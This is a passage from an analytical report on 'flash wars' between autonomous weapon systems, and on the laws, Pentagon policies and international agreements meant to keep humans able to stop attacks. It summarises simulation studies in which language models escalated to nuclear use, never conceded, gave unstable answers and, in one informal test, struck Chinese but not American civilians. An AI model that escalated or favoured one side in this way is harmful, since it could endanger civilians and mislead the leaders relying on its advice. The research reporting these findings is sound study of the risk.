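The time for decisions also shrank. American leaders took 28 minutes to respond to the first warning, and Chinese leaders took five minutes to respond to the show of force. The next American decision came with 73 seconds left before impact.

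The United States would have lost the least by pausing before 05:15. If it had waited half an hour and telephoned Beijing, which it could have done without China's agreement, it might have learned about the sunken ship. The carrier group would still have been in the area, and AMAS would have had no show of force to interpret as preparation for an attack. Price and colleagues think the war would probably not have happened if each system had recommended contacting the other side. They also suggest automatic delays between escalating steps.

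At 05:20 Chinese leaders would have found a pause much harder to accept, because they believed that an American attack could begin at any moment. If they had waited, they might have lost the weapons they were about to use. The American leaders' final decision looks more rushed than necessary. A nuclear strike could not stop missiles 73 seconds from impact, and the United States could have retaliated later from its submarines. Waiting would have risked further Chinese strikes, but the war might have stayed conventional.

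The scenario depends on a lot of bad luck and very obedient leaders. The collision coincides with a Vietnamese military exercise near the border and a surge of protest against the Chinese government, and Chinese leaders then take only five minutes to approve attacks on three countries' forces. Price and colleagues attribute the quick approval to the systems' excellent record up to then. Real officials sometimes do check, as some did in 2026 before calling off the boarding of a Chinese ship.

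### The flash crash of 2010

Something like a flash war has happened in the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares, which was already falling, lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them in the next twenty.

The two American market regulators explained the crash in a joint report that September. An investment fund was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate tied to the volume of trading, without regard to price. High-speed traders' programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Price and colleagues also point to a London trader who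 had been "spoofing", or placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them.

The fund's program treated the high volume as a sign that it could sell more, though its own sales had helped create that volume. AMAS made a similar mistake when it treated the American messages as a sign of danger, even though Chinese preparations had prompted them.

A five-second pause helped to end the crash. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract, and its price soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling a little longer. Today, for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading on every American stock exchange for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

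The analogy works well for how the programs interact, but poorly for the recovery. When share prices fall far enough, somebody has a reason to buy, which pushes the price back up. Nothing similar pushes a war back towards peace. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Fighting outside cyberspace would also usually move more slowly than a market.

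A trading halt works because an exchange can impose it on everyone at once, so no trader has to fear that a rival will keep trading. The exchange can also see every order, so nobody has to take a competitor's word that it has stopped. Opposing armies have no such authority over them. A country that pauses alone may give its opponent time to reload or move its forces closer, and a country that agrees to a joint pause may doubt that the enemy has stopped.

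One side may be able to slow a spiral by itself. In the earlier example, each side's replies were 20% stronger than the moves they answered. If A reprograms its software so that its replies are 20% weaker, each pair of replies multiplies the intensity by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the confrontation slowly fades even though B has changed nothing. This works only if B is reacting to A and hasn't already decided to attack.

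### Whether machines make it tempting to strike first

Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side expects to gain by attacking first. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer argued that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable. They imagine two hostile swarms watching each other at close range. If one side's sensors mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a drone malfunctioned, the swarms could begin firing before anyone checked. Enemies do not test their secret software against each other, so nobody can know in advance how the two swarms would interact.

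Michael Horowitz argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a government that fears losing a war at machine speed has a reason to attack first, or to give its own machines more freedom so that they can keep up.

This temptation depends on how much loss a country can prevent by striking first. Suppose it loses 60 units if it strikes first, 100 if it waits and the enemy strikes, and nothing if it waits and the enemy does not attack. It should then strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If fast autonomous weapons could destroy most of the enemy's forces in the first hour, the losses from striking first might fall to 20 units, and the threshold would fall to 20%. The false estimate of 52% in the earlier spiral would then be enough to start a war.

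But automation can also raise the threshold for striking first. A country with thousands of cheap drones spread over hundreds of sites has less to fear from a first strike than one with a few large airfields. If waiting and being hit meant losing only 65 instead of 100, while striking first still meant losing 60, the country should hold back unless an attack seemed more than 92% likely. Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields shows that the same drones can make a first strike more tempting when the target is a small number of expensive aircraft.

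Better information may also calm a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI could analyse warning data faster and more thoroughly than people, which would give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. It could also produce false alarms like the one Petrov faced in 1983. And if a system saves ten minutes of analysis but the armed forces then plan to respond ten minutes sooner, the president has no more time to decide than before.

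The other reassuring argument is that governments care less about losing machines than about losing people. Lin-Greenberg's small wargames supported this, since the teams that had lost a drone recommended no military strikes. Altmann and Sauer worry about what happens before a government can decide how much the loss matters. If its software has already responded to the loss of one drone by destroying ten, and the enemy's software has retaliated, it is too late for the president to hold back because nobody died in the first clash.

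### RAND's wargame

RAND tested some of these ideas with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its wargame featured the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future where autonomous systems were common. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, much as Schelling's driver throws away the steering wheel. This adds to the danger because greater autonomy also removes the time for someone to intervene.

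The researchers suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, because an attack on crewed forces puts lives at stake. This fits Lin-Greenberg's view that drones make clashes easier to start but less likely to escalate.

One game can reveal a problem planners had overlooked, but not how often it would arise. The players also had to guess how future weapons would behave, and the designers' rules determined what happened when those weapons met.

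### Language models as leaders

Researchers have recently run far more games by letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional countries over 14 days. In each simulation, copies of one model ran all eight countries, and each day a country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The models date from 2023, so their behaviour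 is now mainly of historical interest.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people, which most of these studies do not do. The researchers asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the second half of the exercise, a new autonomous weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams facing the same choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively.

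Some of the differences pointed away from war. The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of the models were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Their discussions were also unrealistically harmonious, so a government that used such a model to rehearse a cabinet debate would probably see very little disagreement.

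*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) followed up on these early results by testing whether users could get more restraint simply by asking for it. It reran a version of the eight-country game ten times under each condition with a small model, Mistral 7B, and scored each country's actions, with higher scores for more escalation.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
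|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
| Request to weigh aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness in the model's output | 3.33 | 48% |
| Request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks. That is a large effect for fewer than 50 extra words, though it comes from ten runs of one weak model. The study did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country might have got its low score by giving up something it should have defended. The result also suggests that a different short instruction could probably make a model more aggressive.

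### The 2026 nuclear simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

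In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the theatre of war. In 76%, the escalation reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, however badly it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, usually after showing restraint, but won six of eight with one. The highest level of escalation it typically reached also rose, from nuclear posturing to threats of all-out attack. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, the result is a reason to worry that testing a military adviser only in relaxed conditions could miss how it behaves under pressure.

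The games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and the opponent wasn't told that the new action was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86% of the games and caused two of the three cases in which a player reached all-out nuclear war. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. A flash war poses a similar problem, because neither side can tell a fault from an attack.

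The game's rules help explain why nuclear use was so common. The side that escalated more generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side could win by gaining enough territory. Real leaders who use a nuclear weapon can't count on that reward. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the training data also contributed, because the models learned from a literature that is full of threats and resolve and contains much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private.

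League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much more restraint than Payne did, using a different game. Their two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute and no assigned goals, and were free to invent any move. The models avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goal, the free choice of moves or something else explains the difference.

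*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the two countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias.

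The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A president who received only one of these answers could not tell from it that asking again might have produced a different one.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it escalates. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the same English text, it launched in 93% of runs when told to do all its reasoning in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of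 the other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

| Study | Format | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries, 14 days | Rare |
| Payne | Two countries, up to 40 turns | 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | Two countries, free choice of moves | None until one side had an explicit goal |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
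| Touchent | One move, no retaliation possible | 0% to 100% of runs |

The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of games and the second a share of answers. Payne's games involved about 31 decisions each. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision would use them at least once in almost half of such games. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the models or the pressure of facing an opponent that is also escalating.

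There is little evidence about more recent models. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test, run in November, in which a country could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by killing 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. It also struck China in ten of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A blog's small experiment is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that the same model advising two governments could favour one of them.

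### From simulated choices to real governments

Militaries already use language models to advise people and shape their discussions, although "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", as Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The simulations show that a model's advice can change with the goal it is given, a deadline, the language used or even from one attempt to the next, so a government should test the exact system and instructions it plans to use.

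Games between language models provide little evidence about how likely two countries are to go to war. Panda and Reddie argue that such games produce data about language models, while a normal wargame is useful because it reveals how people think under pressure. Payne's models never made a concession, but Nikita Khrushchev did in 1962, when he agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. Payne suggests that fear restrained both Khrushchev and Kennedy in that crisis, and that models may lack any equivalent. Real governments also contain people who disagree, whereas Lamparth and colleagues' models invented harmonious teams.

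A model can distort a game as a referee as well as a player. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, GPT-3.5 also described the consequences of each day's actions, so the countries were responding partly to its account of events. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists escalation caused by the referee among the dangers of such games. Matlin would use the games to stress-test AI advisers, but would not let the games guide policy without documented evidence that they are safe for that purpose.

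Wargames can be useful without predicting the future. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The result shocked the participants and helped move American policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun.

None of the language-model studies simulated a flash war, however. The models took turns or answered single questions, so no leader could decide too late. The studies measured how readily a model escalates, but a flash war also depends on how many exchanges happen before a person can step in. Researchers could test the effect of speed by giving human teams automated forces that respond to each other every six hours in some games and every five minutes in others. If the teams stopped most of the slow confrontations but few of the fast ones, that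 would be much better evidence of the danger than another study counting simulated nuclear strikes.

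## Laws and policies on the power to stop

Governments began making rules about stopping attacks before experiments like that one, and some of the rules are more than a century old. Such a rule is most useful if it leaves someone able to halt an attack in practice, if each side can check that the other follows it, and if it hinders an army so little in combat that the army will still follow it when losing.

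### The legal duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers every country bound by a similar duty under customary law, but its version requires attackers to do everything feasible to stop.

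The duty in Article 57 covers much less than a leader may want to stop. It does not forbid a strike on a launcher in empty desert an hour after two governments have agreed terms, but the older Hague Regulations of 1907 do. They require governments to notify their troops of an armistice officially and in good time, and fighting must then stop at once or on the date fixed. The drafters had in mind troops who could receive a notice, and a drone without an antenna has no way to receive one.

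Article 57 also leaves open who has to notice the problem. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the duty binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. That is fair to a private who has neither. But on this reading, nobody has a duty to stop weapons that can't receive orders after launch. A force that attacks too fast for anyone to interrupt would not be breaking the rule either, because nobody would be able to cancel or suspend the attack.

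Other parts of Article 57 make this loophole harder to use. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets beforehand and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons. A commander would find it hard to defend sending a drone that nobody could recall if a recallable one was available and would have done the job equally well. Still, armies have always used weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells, and the law allows them. A shell usually lands within a minute or two of the last look at the target, which leaves little time for the situation to change.

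Suppose that in any hour there is a 5% chance that civilians arrive near a launcher. If weapons take two hours to reach their targets, civilians will have arrived at about 58 of the 600 launchers by the time of impact, compared with about five if the weapons take ten minutes. A government that wants to use slow weapons lawfully therefore needs a way to check the targets again before impact. A person could do this over a video link, or the weapon could do it with its own camera, if its software can recognise a bus and break off the attack. Lawyers may disagree about whether something can become "apparent" to a machine, but either check would protect the civilians equally well.

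High tempo creates another problem, because the duty to stop begins only when someone realises that something is wrong. At Minab, one analyst's note that the site had changed never reached the target database. A court would have to decide whether a fact known to one person was apparent to the whole force. If it was not, an army with badly connected databases is obliged to cancel fewer attacks than a well-organised one, and only the separate duty to verify targets corrects this.

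Enemies can hardly check compliance with Article 57, because they see the strikes that land but not those called off. In combat, the duty is a small burden when a person can still divert a weapon, but a much larger one if an army has to add a video link to every cheap drone.

### Mines that had to become harmless

The closest precedent for a rule about lost links is the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines. Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking boats after it ended, and China's delegates told the Hague conference that the mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese people. The convention set the one-hour limit for drifting contact mines. It also required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they had missed.

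Governments followed these rules poorly, and they could find excuses in the convention itself. It applied only if every country in the war had joined, and Russia never did, so strictly it did not govern the First World War. Countries without suitable mines only had to convert their old ones "as soon as possible". In October 1950 a drifting mine sank the American minesweeper USS *Magpie* off Korea, killing 21 of the 33 people aboard. In March 2022 Turkish navy divers had to defuse a mine that had broken loose and drifted near the Bosphorus without becoming harmless. Russia said that storms had torn Ukrainian mines from their moorings, and Ukraine blamed Russia.

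The one-hour limit matched navies' own interest in not leaving live mines adrift, since the current might carry the mines into their own ships. A similar rule for drones would lack this advantage, because a drone that has lost contact over enemy territory mostly endangers the enemy.

Applied to the automatic plan, the 1907 rule would require each weapon to become harmless an hour after losing its link. Suppose weapons fly for two hours, and the enemy jams 40 of every 100 at random moments. About 20 lose their link in the first hour and become harmless before they can strike, while the other 20 lose it later and still reach their targets. The force then needs 125 weapons to score 100 hits, compared with 100 if jammed weapons carry on and 167 if they abort at once. After a halt order, weapons that have lost their link can keep striking for up to one hour instead of two. That is a reasonable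 compromise for cheap drones, though an hour may be too long if the ceasefire has already begun.

Rivals could check a mine more easily than a drone. A navy that recovers a mine can take it apart and see whether the mechanism works, but a drone's time limit is probably a number in its software, which its owner can change just before a launch. A drone's hardware is easier to inspect. Ukrainian investigators could tell from wreckage that certain Molniya drones carried no antenna, so a rule requiring every armed drone to carry a receiver would be easier to verify than a rule limiting how long it may search.

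### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

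These rules place some constraint on a weapon that has lost its link to its operator. It can't get more input from the operator, so it has to stop once it can no longer keep within its limits.

But the directive leaves the size of those limits to the commander, who could intend a three-day search of an entire country. The directive protects well against some malfunctions, but because the limits reflect what the commander intended at launch, it offers little protection if leaders change their minds. If the president accepts terms on the second day of the launcher war, the weapons in the air will still be within their area and time limits and behaving as intended.

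A weapon can satisfy the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons without having a human supervisor. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision, such as Phalanx, are exempt.

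Just Security notes that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats described it as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a sound reason not to set the same level for a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but the vagueness also means that two officers can approve very different weapons and both be following the policy.

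Maven falls outside the directive, which excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. The exclusion covers software that ranks a thousand targets a day, as long as people and other machines carry out the attack. The directive also excludes mines and cyberweapons, although Scharre expects fighting to unfold fastest in cyberspace.

Directive 3000.09 is public, but a rival can't find out whether any American weapon complies with it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The secrecy protects military information, since a published time limit would tell an enemy how long to hide, but it also prevents the directive from reassuring anyone outside the United States.

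### The missing revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. It may have completed the update without releasing it, since the president also ordered a classified annex to the June memorandum on the same timetable. Until an updated text is published, nobody outside the government can say what has changed, and the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

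The president also ordered a review of the directive every year. CSIS points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, and that more than ten years passed between the first two versions. Annual reviews could close gaps such as the one around Maven before they matter. They could also loosen the limits a little each year, with no single change large enough to cause an argument.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing, sped up deployment or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. His concern for allied troops has a precedent, since the Patriots in Iraq killed British as well as American airmen.

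The Pentagon has fewer people checking these systems than it planned. By February 2026 it had filled three of the ten posts in its responsible-AI office, and by April it had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which summarizes a Government Accountability Office audit. The department is also assembling a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth's staff are to propose its first commander to Trump by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Having one headquarters for all the drones could make it simpler to send a halt order, if that headquarters is given the job.

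Congress may write its own version. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. It would require:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene in an attack or terminate it
- fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- records of how a system selected its targets
- a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

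The draft goes further than the directive on the ability to halt a weapon, because an operator could do so for any reason, including a telephone call from the enemy's government. It is less clear what requiring a way to halt would mean for a jammed weapon. A strict reading might rule out any drone that flies beyond radio range, and a force would then lose some of the hits that made such drones attractive. The register of near misses would have almost no effect on combat performance and might reveal a shared fault before it killed anyone. But it depends on people reporting their own mistakes, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its main testing office by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more of the details to the Pentagon, and the Senate's provisions may not survive.

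### Who holds the switch

Even a weapon that can always be stopped raises the question of who should have the power to stop it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the revision of the directive and also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to take corrective action as needed. This definition is sensible but sets no time limit. A force that took nine hours to notice a fault and stop its weapons would still meet it, even if they had carried out 75 wrong strikes by then.

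The memorandum's rules on companies are much firmer. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

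The clause followed the dispute of February and March in which Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run unsupervised weapons. The Pentagon replied that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use what they had bought, within the law. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against the company unprecedented and coercive. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

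The White House defends the clause mainly on two grounds, that relying on one supplier leaves troops exposed if that supplier withdraws, and that responsibility for war should run from voters through the president to the soldier. A case from Ukraine supports both. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite network, to Crimea for a naval drone attack on Russia's fleet. He said agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major escalation. Whether or not his judgement was good, Ukrainian voters could not hold him to account for it.

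Critics have attacked the memorandum as a whole more than this clause. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little guidance on how to protect them. EPIC also objects that it replaced a Biden-era memorandum with more emphasis on human rights. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

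A supplier that refuses in advance to let its model run unsupervised weapons acts as a check before any weapon exists, but the threat of losing all federal business may discourage companies from refusing. The memorandum creates no outside check to replace this one. Anyone who thinks governments are the most likely source of reckless decisions will consider that a serious loss.

But a supplier's switch would be a poor way to halt an attack already under way, and on this point the government has the stronger case. The company probably doesn't know where the weapons are, what they are attacking or whether the president is talking to the enemy. It might switch off the software that guides defensive interceptors along with the software that chooses targets. A hacker who broke into the company could do the same.

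The clause could still slow a necessary halt, because a supplier with many customers may be the first to discover a fault common to their systems. Suppose a company finds one while a force is making 1,000 strikes a day. If officials take six hours to approve switching the system off, the force will make another 250 strikes in that time. If the contract names an officer who can approve it at any hour within 30 minutes, the force will make about 21. The memorandum does not prevent such an arrangement, which would barely weaken the force in combat. Rivals could not verify the arrangement, but it would be useful even if they did not know about it.

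### Promises between governments

American policy binds only American forces, and a government that keeps the power to stop may fear that its opponent has not done the same. Governments have tried to make promises to each other in three ways.

| Measure | What it offers on stopping | Can a rival check? | Cost in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Almost none |
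| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | States should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour | No | Low, because each state judges for itself |
| Geneva talks, decision of November 2026 | Nothing yet | Undecided | Depends on the limits |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the nuclear statement at a meeting in Lima. It is short and non-binding, and it doesn't cover the software that detects an attack or advises on a response. A president who had six minutes to decide and a high-confidence recommendation from such software would still comply with it. Even so, it applies where a human decision matters most, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The Senate committee's draft would write the American promise into law by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

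Inspectors could not confirm that either country keeps the promise without examining its nuclear command system, which neither would allow. Both countries may keep it anyway. Both presidents presumably want to make this decision themselves, and a promise that requires no sacrifice needs less checking than one a country could gain an advantage by breaking.

The United States launched the political declaration in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. Its language on deactivation closely follows the Pentagon's own principles and, like them, covers unintended behaviour but not a change of political aim. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final one left this out. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, so it mainly records positions that the United States and its partners would have taken anyway. It could still help allies who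 fight together if they agree on what a halt order looks like and whose drones will respond to it.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons include the countries that matter most. Governments have held them since 2013 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. On 21 November 2026 the governments agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text, but the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

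The convention works by consensus, so any member can block the result. Two years is also a long time for this technology, given that Russia's V2U drone entered service less than two years before the decision. If the experts want a rule that rivals can verify, they could start with physical features that show up in wreckage, such as a working receiver or a battery that limits flight time. The ban many campaigners prefer, on weapons without "meaningful human control", would cover far more cases, but a government accused of breaking it could always claim that an operator had been monitoring the weapon on a screen.

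### Agreed delays and crisis communication

Two governments could adopt the automatic delays that Price and colleagues suggested by agreeing that their forces will wait an hour before retaliating for a small incident. In the earlier spiral, replies every five minutes made the confrontation about nine times as intense within an hour. With an hour's delay, there would be only one reply in that time, 20% stronger than the original incident, and there would be time to wake both leaders before it.

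Rivals can check whether a country waited an agreed time before striking better than they can check whether a human approved the strike. No outsider can tell whether an officer or a program ordered a strike, but radars and satellites on both sides record when it happened. If countries agree to wait an hour after an incident, a missile that arrives after four minutes is a violation, whoever launched it. However, rivals can detect the violation only after the strike, and a country that breaks the agreement deliberately may have gained a good deal by then.

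The harm from a one-hour delay depends on the incident. In the earlier figures, a day of war causes a loss of 10 units and uncontrolled escalation a loss of 10,000. If the delay only makes a war one hour longer, it adds about 0.4 units of loss and is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of escalation by one in 24,000. But if the incident is the start of a real attack, waiting could raise a country's losses from 60 units to 100. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to cut the chance of escalation by 0.4 percentage points, about a hundred times as much.

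A workable agreement would therefore need exceptions that let ships shoot down incoming missiles at once and end the delay after an attack above a certain size. The Pentagon's directive already separates supervised defence of bases and ships from other uses of autonomous weapons, so negotiators could start from that distinction. Setting the threshold for a large attack would be harder, because an enemy who knows it may fire just too few missiles to trigger an immediate reply.

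An hour's delay is useful only if the leaders can reach each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages took so many hours to arrive that Khrushchev had his decision to remove the missiles read out on Moscow radio. Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. Such a link is useful only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, but Beijing declined the call.

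A battle in Syria is better evidence for crisis communication. In February 2018, several hundred fighters on the Syrian government's side, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a post near Khasham that held American troops. American officers telephoned their Russian counterparts on a line the two forces used to keep their aircraft apart. The Russians said the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then fought the attackers for about four hours and killed dozens, perhaps many more. The calls did not prevent the battle, but neither government retaliated against the other. The officers had time to call because the attackers came by road.

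In a faster clash, software could send the first message itself, for instance to report that a drone had fired without orders. But a real attacker would send the same message to gain time. The message is more believable if the sender also does something an attacker would not, such as turning its other aircraft round within range of the enemy's radar, which is possible only if those aircraft still obey a recall.

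Governments could also tell each other in peacetime how long their forces take to stop, so that both would know which late strikes to expect after a ceasefire. This would be a smaller sacrifice than a delay, since no one would have to hold fire. Military staffs would still dislike it, because a halting time of two hours gives an enemy a fair idea of how long the weapons fly and how far away they are launched. They would be tempted to claim four hours instead. The enemy could check that claim only after a ceasefire, when the other side could use the extra two hours to pass off deliberate strikes as accidents.
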